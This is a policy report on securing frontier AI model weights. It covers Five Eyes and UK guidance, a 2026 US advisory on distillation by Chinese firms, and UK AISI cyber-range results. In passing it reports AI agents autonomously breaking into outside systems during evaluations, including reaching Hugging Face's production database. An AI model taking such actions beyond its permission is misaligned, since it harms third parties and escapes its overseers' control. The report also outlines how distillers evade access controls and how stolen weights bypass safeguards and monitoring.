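The evidence from 2026 is less direct. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures for protecting know-how, but this is a cautious guess about the easiest ones. The SL5 Task Force, which includes security staff from frontier developers, still treats SL5 as at least two years away. Developers therefore probably fall well short of SL5, but the public evidence doesn't show whether any of them now meets SL3 or SL4. They have good reason to keep some details of their defences secret, so a government that wants a reliable answer would need to inspect those defences or pay someone else to do it.

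## Weights as high-value assets: guidance from the Five Eyes cyber agencies

Government cyber agencies have published advice on protecting AI systems, mostly for ordinary companies and public bodies. They treat weights as high-value assets that deserve more protection than most files because they are expensive to produce and attractive to thieves. That reasoning applies to any expensive model, whether or not it could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

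### Who the agencies are and what they can require

The Five Eyes are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence. Each has an agency that helps organisations defend their networks, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in the United Kingdom. The NSA and the FBI usually sign joint guidance as well.

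None of this guidance binds developers. The agencies offer the 2023 guidelines "as is", and in 2024 they told readers to adapt the measures to their own circumstances. When the data guidance came out in May 2025, CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only "encouraged" defence contractors, federal agencies and infrastructure operators to review it.

The advice can still reach developers through their customers, because a developer that refuses a customer's security demands might lose the sale. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) tells organisations to require a threat model from the AI system's main developer, which describes who might attack the system and how. It also suggests considering security requirements when drawing up contracts.

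### The 2023 guidelines: weights as one asset among many

The UK and US agencies published NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023 with partners from 16 other countries, including Japan, Nigeria and Chile. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and RAND were among the contributors.

The agencies warn that attackers increasingly see AI systems as "high value targets". They ask organisations to work out what each AI-related asset is worth to them, including models, data, prompts and logs, and to note which assets represent significant investment. The guidance discusses weights mainly as something an attacker might acquire. An attacker who has the weights has direct access to the model and may be able to reconstruct what it does or the data behind it. The agencies add that an attacker may also be able to reconstruct these indirectly, by sending the model many queries.

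The NCSC and its partners name these protections:

- standard cybersecurity practice;
- access controls on models, data and the systems used to train them, during research as well as in live use;
- separate environments for sensitive code and data;
- controls on the query interface, to detect and prevent attempts to extract confidential information;
- logs of the queries that users send;
- a cryptographic hash or signature for each weight file as soon as training ends.

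A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Customers can use it to check that nobody has tampered with the weights, but it doesn't prevent theft, because a stolen copy has the same hash as the original. The other measures are more relevant to theft, but the agencies describe them loosely. For example, they ask for "appropriate" access controls, and a developer could use that word for controls that let 500 employees copy the weights.

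The agencies also advise organisations to isolate and scan imported weight files, because a malicious file could run an attacker's code on the machine that loads it.

The guidelines cover anyone who provides an AI system, including companies that build their own models, but the agencies aimed them primarily at providers that use models hosted by an organisation or reached through an external API. For example, a company that sells clinics an appointment-booking assistant that sends each request to OpenAI's API has no weights to protect. Frontier developers are not the main audience, though they can follow the same advice and several helped to write it.

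### The 2024 guidance: weights as "the essence of the AI system"

*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published in April 2024 by agencies in all five countries, is much more specific. The NSA and its partners call weights "the essence of the AI system," devote a section to them, and include further measures for them elsewhere in the guidance.

| Measure | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
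|---|---|---|
| Encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a device built to protect keys | Using a copied file or a stolen disk | The computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model |
| Store weights in a vault or a separate, highly restricted part of the network | Reaching the weights from an ordinary office computer | Theft by someone with permission to enter |
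| Require two people for access to weights | Theft by one bribed employee | Two people working together, or an intruder using both accounts |
| Make APIs return only the data a task needs | Working back from outputs to the training data | Learning from the ordinary answers |
| Disable unneeded hardware connections and guard against leaking signals | Sending weights out over a forgotten connection, or eavesdropping on the equipment | Theft over the connections still in use |
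| Log inputs, outputs and unusual behaviour by users | Stealing weights unnoticed | A theft that finishes before anyone reads the alert |

Most of these measures are concrete enough for an auditor to check. One of them, two-person control, is also part of RAND's third security level. But the agencies ask for hardware protection only "as feasible". They also don't say which attackers the measures as a whole should stop, so an organisation could adopt every one and still not know whether it could keep out a foreign spy agency.

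The guidance is for organisations that run AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud, using systems developed by someone else. It does not cover organisations that only use an AI service run by another company. NSA (2024) announced the guidance as support for defence companies and the owners of national security systems.

This audience affects what the guidance can achieve. Suppose a shipbuilder downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on confidential repair manuals and runs it on its own servers. A spy who copies the fine-tuned weights might recover parts of the manuals, and an intruder who changes them could make the model give dangerous repair advice. The guidance would help the shipbuilder prevent both, but it would not keep the underlying model from a foreign state, because anyone can download it.

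The two aims coincide if a developer lets a customer run a closed frontier model on the customer's own servers. A thief could then steal the model from either company, so the customer's security matters as much as the developer's. But a state that wants to steal a model kept only on its developer's machines has to break into those machines, and the agencies did not write this guidance for that case.

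### The 2025 guidance: protecting what the weights learn

NSA's *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the same agencies except Canada's, never uses the word "weights". It refers a few times to "model parameters", mostly in advice on protecting the training process from tampering.

The NSA and its partners are concerned that an attacker who can change a model's training data can influence its weights, and therefore its behavior, without ever seeing the weights. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains have expired. An attacker can buy one and put different images there for the next developer to download. The agencies cite research that put the cost of controlling enough of a collection to influence a model at roughly $1,000, and in one case as little as $60.

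The guidance recommends ten practices:

1. Use reliable sources and record where data came from.
2. Check that nobody has altered data in storage or transit.
3. Sign approved versions digitally.
4. Process data on trusted infrastructure, including secure enclaves.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and control access to it.
6. Encrypt it.
7. Store it on certified devices.
8. Use privacy-preserving techniques, such as masking personal details.
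9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Keep reassessing the risks.

The agencies recommend these measures to keep data accurate and confidential, but a developer could also use several of them to guard weights, since an encrypted, access-controlled server protects any file on it. The agencies are again writing mainly for organisations that use AI in daily operations, such as defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

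### Whether the agencies cite a model's own hacking ability

None of the three texts gives a model's offensive cyber capability as the reason to protect its weights, although two passages come fairly close.

In the 2023 guidelines, the NCSC and its partners warn that some threats may grow "as AI itself enables new, automated attack vectors". This warning is about attackers using AI, so it applies even to models that can't hack anything. If AI makes it easier to break into networks, a hospital has more reason to protect a model that reads X-rays. The agencies also tell organisations to recognise where access to an asset "enables an attacker". That could include stealing a model and using it to attack someone else, but the agencies don't mention such an attack.

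The NSA and its partners come closer in the 2024 text, where they say that malicious actors may seek to "co-opt deployed AI systems and apply them to malicious ends". This description would cover both stealing a model to write exploits and taking over a shop's chatbot to send customers scam messages. But when the agencies explain why weights in particular need protection, they cite the computing power, data and research that went into them, a reason that doesn't depend on malicious use.

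The intended audience probably explains much of this. The 2023 guidelines cover every kind of machine learning, including systems that detect fraud or sort photographs, and few of their readers would have owned a model useful to a hacker. The timing also matters because UK AISI places 2023 models at apprentice level on cyber tasks.

Ranking weights by cost has the same weakness as the computing threshold in Biden's 2023 order, because a small, cheap model trained on exploit code would rank low.

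### The June 2026 warning about frontier models

The Five Eyes agencies discussed offensive cyber capability much more directly in a three-page statement on 22 June 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered cyber threats are months away, not years* reports them saying that frontier models would fundamentally transform cyber attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The statement named no company or model. NDTV's *'The Timeline Is Months'* attributes it to the alliance's intelligence oversight council, while Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) attributes it to the leaders of the cyber agencies, which fits the subject better.

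The agencies warned that AI makes attacks easier for less skilled people and shortens the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it. They told organisations to patch software quickly, limit access to critical systems and expose less to the internet. According to Scripps News' *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*, they also recommended replacing old systems and using AI for defence.

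None of the advice in these news reports concerns model weights, though the short statement they describe could include a line about weights that journalists left out. The reported advice suits its audience, because the head of a water company can patch the company's software but has no control over an AI developer's servers.

The 2024 guidance and the 2026 statement each contain part of the argument for protecting weights on cyber grounds. In 2024 the agencies asked for strong protection of weights but gave the weights' cost as the reason. In 2026 they described the danger of cyber-capable models but, as far as the coverage shows, asked potential victims to improve their defences. The agencies don't appear to have combined the two parts publicly.

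Computer Weekly links the warning to concerns that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may rapidly catch up with American AI. Stealing weights is one way they could do so, and distillation is another.

### What the September 2026 advisory alleges

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* without the other Five Eyes countries. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024 from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

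They describe how the companies get around American developers' restrictions on users in China. A company buys access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from. It spreads requests over many accounts and cloud services, and if a provider blocks one route, software switches to another. It also buys premium subscriptions in bulk and shares them among its developers.

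According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies allege that by mid-2026 Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' step-by-step reasoning. They also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of data gained through distillation.

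The White House had made a similar accusation in Michael Kratsios's April memorandum, and the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models. In the September advisory, three agencies back the accusation and name more companies, but outsiders can't easily check their claims about who was behind the accounts.

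The agencies' main concern is that the campaigns threaten "U.S. technological leadership". CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, warned that the campaigns could close the gap with American companies. The agencies also warn that better Chinese models could strengthen cyberattacks and military operations against the United States and its allies, according to Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction*. Cyber capability is therefore one of several reasons for acting, although this warning is about protecting the models' answers, not their weights.

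They don't appear to have shown that distillation gave any particular model its hacking skill. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which writes exploits nearly as well as Mythos Preview, only weeks before the advisory. Better reasoning may well have helped the model write exploits, but the allegation about Z.ai concerns reasoning in general.

### Why guarding weights doesn't stop distillation

Distillers need only a model's answers, which the developer sends to paying customers, so the copying can continue even if encryption, vaults and two-person control all work perfectly.

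Even a limit of one megabyte per second, which would stretch the theft of two terabytes of weights over about 23 days, would do little to stop someone from collecting the model's answers. A million answers of 750 words each come to roughly a billion tokens but only about five gigabytes, which could be transferred at that rate in under an hour and a half. Ten billion tokens would take about 14 hours. A limit tight enough to prevent this would also cut off the developer's customers.

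The agencies had partly anticipated the problem. The 2023 guidelines distinguished stealing weights from querying a model and recommended separate controls on queries. In 2024 the agencies advised organisations to watch for attempts to collect a model's responses in bulk.

### What the agencies ask developers to do about it

The advisory recommends three immediate steps, which MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* lists:

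- get better at detecting unusual prompts, accounts, networks and patterns of use;
- subtly alter responses to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training;
- share intelligence with other model providers, cloud platforms and the resellers that combine several APIs.

Warning signs of distillation include accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that quickly hit their usage limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Help Net Security reports that the agencies also want stronger identity checks. A developer that suspects distillation can limit how much reasoning the model shows, vary the model's style, or quietly move the customer to a weaker model.

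These measures could also affect legitimate customers. Distillation is common and often permitted. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that academics routinely distil companies' models for research. A university team that runs an experiment all weekend might look like a distiller. If the developer silently gives the team worse answers, the team may unknowingly publish wrong results. Identity checks seem fairer, since an honest customer knows about them and can respond.

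Distillers can also adapt. According to the NSA and its partners, Chinese companies already test answer quality to detect countermeasures. A company that noticed a drop in quality could move to another account.

This makes the third step especially useful. Suppose a distiller spreads a million requests evenly over 1,000 accounts at five providers. Each account sends 1,000 requests, as a busy programmer might, and each provider sees only 200 of the accounts. If the providers compare payment details and the timing of requests, they are much more likely to recognise that the accounts belong to one customer.

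## UK assessments of AI-enabled cyber threats

Two British government bodies study how AI helps attackers. The NCSC forecasts how criminals and hostile states will use it, and UK AISI tests what individual models can do. Their findings have become much more alarming since 2024. The UK has asked developers to protect their model weights, but usually in other documents and for other reasons.

### The NCSC's forecasts of January 2024 and May 2025

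The NCSC uses the standard terms of British intelligence assessments to state its confidence, and each term stands for a range of probabilities. "Almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" 80–90%, "likely" 55–75%, "a realistic possibility" 40–50%, "unlikely" 25–35% and "a remote chance" at most 5%.

The NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which looks two years ahead, in January 2024 and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025.

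| Subject | January 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall effect of AI | Almost certain to increase the volume and impact of attacks | Almost certain to make attacks more frequent and intense |
| Where AI helps most | Studying targets and tricking people, both almost certain to become more effective | Finding and exploiting software flaws, highly likely to be the most significant development |
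| Who gains help with exploits | Highly likely to be only attackers who are already capable | Highly likely to include skilled attackers looking for unknown flaws; almost certain to include others exploiting known ones |
| Spread of AI hacking tools | Almost certain that capable groups will sell them | Highly likely to give more states and criminals access |
| Critical systems | No judgement | A realistic possibility that they become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences don't keep up |
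| Advanced attacks with no human help | No judgement | Unlikely by 2027 |
| Theft of AI models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The main change in the NCSC's assessments between 2024 and 2025 was a greater concern about attackers using AI to exploit software flaws. In 2024 it focused on criminals with poor English using chatbots to write convincing emails that pose as a bank, or using AI to find the valuable documents among stolen files. By 2025 attackers were already exploiting some flaws within days of their disclosure, and the NCSC was almost certain that AI would shorten this time further, which is most dangerous for organisations that are slow to install updates. The agency saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027, so it expected the gap between well-protected systems and the rest to widen.

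Both forecasts included caveats. The 2024 forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI, and in 2025 the NCSC wrote that technical surprise was likely.

The NCSC's judgement about attacks with no human help now looks the least accurate. In the campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025, people still chose the targets. But ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* describes several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside systems autonomously, including one in which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's production database. No hostile group ordered that attack, so it isn't quite what the NCSC was forecasting, but it does suggest that a skilled person no longer has to guide every advanced intrusion.

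In December 2026 the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, Help Net Security reports. That would include the NCSC's own May 2025 assessment. Haigh also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

In its latest annual review, covering the year to August 2026, the NCSC predicts repeated AI-powered attacks on UK infrastructure over the next two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks that year and judged 80 of them nationally significant. These figures cover all cyberattacks, whether or not they involved AI.

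There is some evidence of a sharp rise since then. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He gave no breakdown, and the increase may partly reflect victims becoming quicker to suspect AI.

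### Which attackers gain, and why theft is missing

In 2024 the NCSC sorted attackers into three groups by skill. It expected novices to gain the most in phishing and password theft, though from a low base. Highly capable states would gain less in these areas because they were already good at them, but they were best placed to use AI for advanced work, such as writing new malware. The middle group, which included organised criminals and companies that sell hacking services to states, would gain mainly in studying targets, tricking people and extracting data.

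The NCSC based this ranking on access to scarce resources, because advanced uses of AI required money, expertise and good training data. It saw a realistic possibility that some states held enough malware to train a model to write more. In 2025 it still thought that only highly capable states could use AI to its full potential in the near term. It expected everyone else to rely on commercial and open-source models, and skilled criminals to look for ways around the safeguards.

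Stolen weights would undermine this reasoning, because a mid-ranking state could use a frontier model without paying to train it or collecting the data. The NCSC's list of ways attackers get AI tools omits weight theft, which could be the fastest way for an attacker to move up a group.

The omission is partly a matter of scope, since the 2024 assessment expressly excludes threats to AI tools themselves. The 2025 assessment does discuss attacks on AI systems, and warns that developers may rush out models at the expense of security. It describes how an intruder could use a badly secured AI system to reach the company's other systems, but doesn't discuss theft of the model itself.

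### How UK AISI measures hacking ability

UK AISI uses two main kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In cyber ranges, it has to carry an attack through a whole simulated network.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

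A month later, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the network in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be chance. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial systems, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. UK AISI concluded that developers can make a model noticeably better at hacking without releasing a new one. The most dangerous weights a developer has to protect may therefore belong to a version it has not released.

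The institute also tracks how quickly models are improving. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months.

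If a model can handle 16-minute tasks, the slower of those rates implies that a model a year later could handle tasks of about 45 minutes, while the faster rate implies about an hour and a half. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though UK AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a lasting change.

These estimates are less precise than they look. UK AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses of how long the others would take. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could no longer measure the model's limit. UK AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to make old and new models comparable, which understates what the newer ones can do. However, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, so the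 trend doesn't depend on any one model's results.

### What an undefended network can't show

UK AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because The Last Ones has no defenders who might stop an attack partway through.

Zero Energy, the hardened network in the December 2026 tests, partly answered that. UK AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The network has separate groups of Windows systems for office work, network management and research, and each machine runs software that automatically looks for malicious activity. The models had to obtain a scrambled form of the research administrator's password.

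Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that UK AISI spent five months designing and building the network, and that a model solved it the first time the institute used it.

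The models had some unplanned help from a mistake in the router's settings, which let them reach protected internal services without first breaking through the outer machines, though they still had no login details. UK AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

UK AISI nevertheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, a larger budget or a human assistant might improve them. This is a reasonable claim about the models' skill, but it is less convincing about real break-ins because the router mistake and the absence of human defenders both made the network easier to attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would give a security team plenty of time to notice it if the company had one on duty overnight. Haigh similarly said in Infosecurity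 Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the tests provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

### What the UK has asked developers to do about weights

Most of the UK's requests to developers came before these results. In October 2023, days before the UK hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*. It suggested nine sets of practices to frontier developers, one of which was security controls, "including securing model weights". DSIT was concerned that someone could steal a poorly secured model before its developer had added safeguards.

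That argument is about misuse and would apply equally to a thief who wanted the model for cyberattacks and one who wanted help with a biological weapon. DSIT presented the practices as options, and no developer had to adopt any of them.

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 at the Seoul summit, which the UK and South Korea co-hosted. The commitments were more specific about when weights need protection. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and to explain how it would keep risks below them. The commitments list strong security controls for unreleased weights as one way to do this. The companies also promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights.

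The commitments come closer than anything else the UK has sponsored to treating AI cyber capability as a reason to protect model weights. A company that counts large-scale cyberattacks as a severe risk, and finds that its model could enable them, would have a clear reason under the commitments to tighten its security. But the companies choose the risks and the thresholds, and the commitments don't single out cyberattacks. They are also voluntary, so a government can criticize a company that breaks them but can't fine it.

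The commitments also cover only "unreleased" weights. Z.ai signed them under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. Its promise to protect weights would have applied to GLM-5.3 for the two weeks that the company held the weights back, but not after anyone could download them.

In January 2025 the UK published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which NCSC staff produced with DSIT. It has 13 principles for organisations that develop or use AI. Developers "shall" put proportionate protections in place where model weights could be confidential. The code is voluntary, and "shall" marks only what an organisation must do to claim that it follows the code.

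The condition requires protection for the sake of confidentiality, so a company's private model for predicting sales would need it, but an open-weight model that can write exploits would not. "Proportionate" could mean stronger protection for a more dangerous model, but it could equally refer to the commercial value of the weights.

The code may become more influential because it forms the basis of a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. Companies and public bodies could write that standard into their contracts, which would make it binding on their suppliers. However, a frontier developer that sells access to a model might have to meet the standard only for the service it sells.

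### The government's position on legislation in 2026

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would look for suitable legislation to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, it had not settled what those requirements should be. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

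On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. Its main concern was severe risks to human rights. Such a bill could cover the security of model weights, but the government does not have to act on the committee's recommendation.

In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The main legislation available to him was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, and the government was considering how to use it to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, responded that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on AI developers. She said even the reporting duty might apply only to victims of an attack, such as operators of essential services.

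The bill, as introduced in November 2025, could still protect some weights indirectly by extending cybersecurity duties to the large data centres that store them. But those duties would depend on a data centre's size, not on the capabilities of the models it holds. Narayan also acknowledged that companies outside the UK develop much of the technology the country relies on. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but OpenAI and Anthropic could store all their weights outside the UK, where British data-centre rules would not apply.

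Burnham has since called for a "Manchester compact" on AI, which he wants the G20 countries to sign in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The four safeguards he proposed are human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of developers, and public benefit. An independent assessor could examine how a company guards its weights, but Burnham did not list weight security as a safeguard.

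### How far the two strands of UK policy connect

British officials have mostly responded to evidence of AI cyber capability by telling potential victims to defend themselves. After UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, the business secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote an open letter to business leaders. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports that she urged them to discuss cyber risks at board level, rehearse their incident response and consider insurance. In December, Haigh advised reducing internet exposure, installing fixes within hours and keeping tested backups.

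The NCSC has occasionally addressed developers as well. After AI agents broke into outside systems during evaluations, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and plans for the unexpected in an August 2026 NCSC statement. He was concerned with models that act without permission and did not mention theft.

When the NCSC announced its May 2025 assessment of AI-enabled cyber threats, it also promoted the new code of practice as a way to develop and use AI securely. It did not argue that model weights need stronger protection as models get better at hacking.

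The clearest official link between AI capability and weight security is in *Secure AI infrastructure*, a request for information from industry that the UK government published on 29 January 2026. The government wrote that AI models become more attractive to sophisticated attackers as they become "more capable and more valuable", and that their weights could be stolen as a result. This ties the need for security to capability in general, so the same reasoning would apply to a model that designs medicines. The request also doesn't require anyone to improve their security.

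In its report on Zero Energy, UK AISI pointed out that a real attacker using a frontier model would face safeguards and monitoring. Someone who stole the weights could avoid both. UK AISI switched the safeguards off for its tests, so the results better indicate what a thief could do with the model than what an ordinary customer could. This evidence would support a stronger argument for protecting weights, but the institute doesn't appear to have made that argument in public.

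The two strands are therefore largely separate, for understandable reasons. The NCSC advises thousands of British organisations, nearly all of which have no frontier weights to protect. Officials may also discuss model theft privately with developers. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber capability during 2027, based on UK AISI's estimate of how far open models lag behind. A theft could expose a British hospital to that capability some months sooner, but the hospital would need to fix its software either way.

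## The 2025 US turn to voluntary partnership

Within four months of President Trump's return to office, his administration had dropped both federal requirements on model weights. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which ended developers' duty to report how they protected their weights. In May the Commerce Department withdrew the export rule, which required a licence to send certain closed-weight models abroad. Since then the administration has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements with developers.

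The 2025 turn was partly a shift from mandates to partnership, as people often describe it, but the mandates required less than the word suggests, and much of the partnership already existed.

### What changed for developers

Biden's order required developers to tell Commerce how they protected model weights, but it set no minimum standard. A developer that let researchers copy weights to their laptops could have reported this and continued to allow it. The revocation ended the reporting requirement.

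| Federal duty or offer | Under President Biden | After May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on how developers protect weights | Compulsory for developers that Commerce surveyed | None |
| Licence to send certain closed weights abroad | Compulsory under the January 2025 rule | Rule withdrawn |
| Minimum security for weights held in the United States | None | None |
| Government tests before release | Voluntary | Voluntary |
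| Government help against foreign spies | Offered in the 2024 memorandum | Still offered, under a new memorandum from June 2026 |

Inside the United States, then, the government mostly lost information. This matters because officials can't warn a careless developer if they don't know it is careless. But the White House objected largely to where the order might lead. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House published in July, says the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

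The voluntary testing began before the Trump administration. The AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Trump also kept his options for pressuring companies. The Action Plan recommends the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to impose the reporting duty, as one way to invest in new manufacturing technologies.

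### The Action Plan's one recommendation on theft

Trump commissioned the AI Action Plan through Executive Order 14179, three days after taking office. The plan makes a long list of recommendations under three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. AGORA's database entry, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), classes it as applying primarily to the government, not the private sector.

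Three of Trump's advisers, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, signed the introduction. They wrote that the United States must prevent its advanced technologies "from being misused or stolen by malicious actors". They treated misuse and theft as separate dangers, and didn't write that a thief might use a stolen model to attack computer networks.

The passage on theft, headed "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations", is in the innovation pillar. Its stated reason for working with industry is to maintain American leadership in AI while taking account of national security. Its one recommended action is for the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to collaborate with leading developers in helping companies protect their innovations from "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others".

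That phrase covers everyone from an amateur guessing passwords to a spy agency with a billion-dollar budget, so developers can't tell from it whether to aim for RAND's SL2 or SL5. The plan sets no deadline for the collaboration, and "AI innovations" could mean weights, chip designs or research methods. Officials could reasonably claim to have followed the recommendation if they met developers' security staff once a year and shared some advice. "Cyber" here describes people who attack developers, so the passage isn't about a model's own hacking ability.

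### Data centres for government secrets

The plan is far stricter about data centres for military and intelligence use. These must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is roughly the kind of attacker RAND's SL5 is meant to stop. The White House recommended new technical standards for high-security AI data centres and wider use of classified computing by agencies.

The reason for these standards is that agencies will probably use AI with some of their most sensitive data. A building that protects an agency's data won't protect the model's weights if the developer keeps another copy on ordinary machines for other customers. Developers could apply the new standards to their own buildings, but the plan doesn't ask them to.

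### Testing for cyber risk

In the plan's last pillar, the White House warned that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks in areas such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It recommended that CAISI work with developers to evaluate frontier models for these risks.

The argument for testing American models is that they are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. If an American model can break into a power company today, the government should expect that a foreign model will soon be able to do the same, and use the time to prepare. In 2024, NTIA made a similar argument for monitoring closed models to anticipate what future open models could do.

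Theft of the weights would take away the advance warning, as it would under NTIA's plan. The White House did not use this to justify stronger protection for models that do well on the hacking tests, and its plan does not recommend any change in a developer's security after a worrying result.

In a passage on critical infrastructure, the plan also predicts that better coding skills will make AI more useful for both cyber offence and defence. It recommends that infrastructure operators adopt AI tools for defence and share threat information. The plan therefore responds to AI cyber capability with tests and better defences, much as British officials have.

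The passages on theft, data centres and testing are in three different pillars of the plan, and none refers to the others. If the White House had left cyberattacks out of the testing passage, the recommendation on theft would have had the same reason and covered the same developers. On that basis, the plan neither states nor implies that cyber capability is a reason to protect weights.

CAISI has a role in all three areas, so its staff could connect them. An evaluator who found that a model could take over a network could ask a colleague to check how the developer stores the model's weights. The plan neither prevents nor requires this.

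### How support for open weights affects the argument

The plan mentions model weights by name only in its passage on open models, which notes that academic researchers often need access to the weights. The White House argued that start-ups can use open models without depending on one supplier, and that businesses and governments can use them with data too sensitive to send to another company. It wanted American open models to become global standards. It asked NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them, but left each developer to decide whether to publish its weights.

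This fits fairly well with the plan's reason for preventing theft. A company can strengthen American leadership both by choosing to publish one model that people around the world build on and by choosing to keep a better one from its rivals.

The plan's approach to weights fits much less well with an argument from cyber capability. Suppose CAISI tests a closed model and finds that it can take over a defended network. Under the plan, agencies should help the developer protect the weights from theft, but the developer may still publish them, because the plan has no exception for models with dangerous hacking skills. An official who wanted to protect weights because of those skills would also need a standard for when publication is acceptable, such as NTIA's marginal-risk test.

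### CAISI's agreements with developers

The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". However, the renamed institute continued to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

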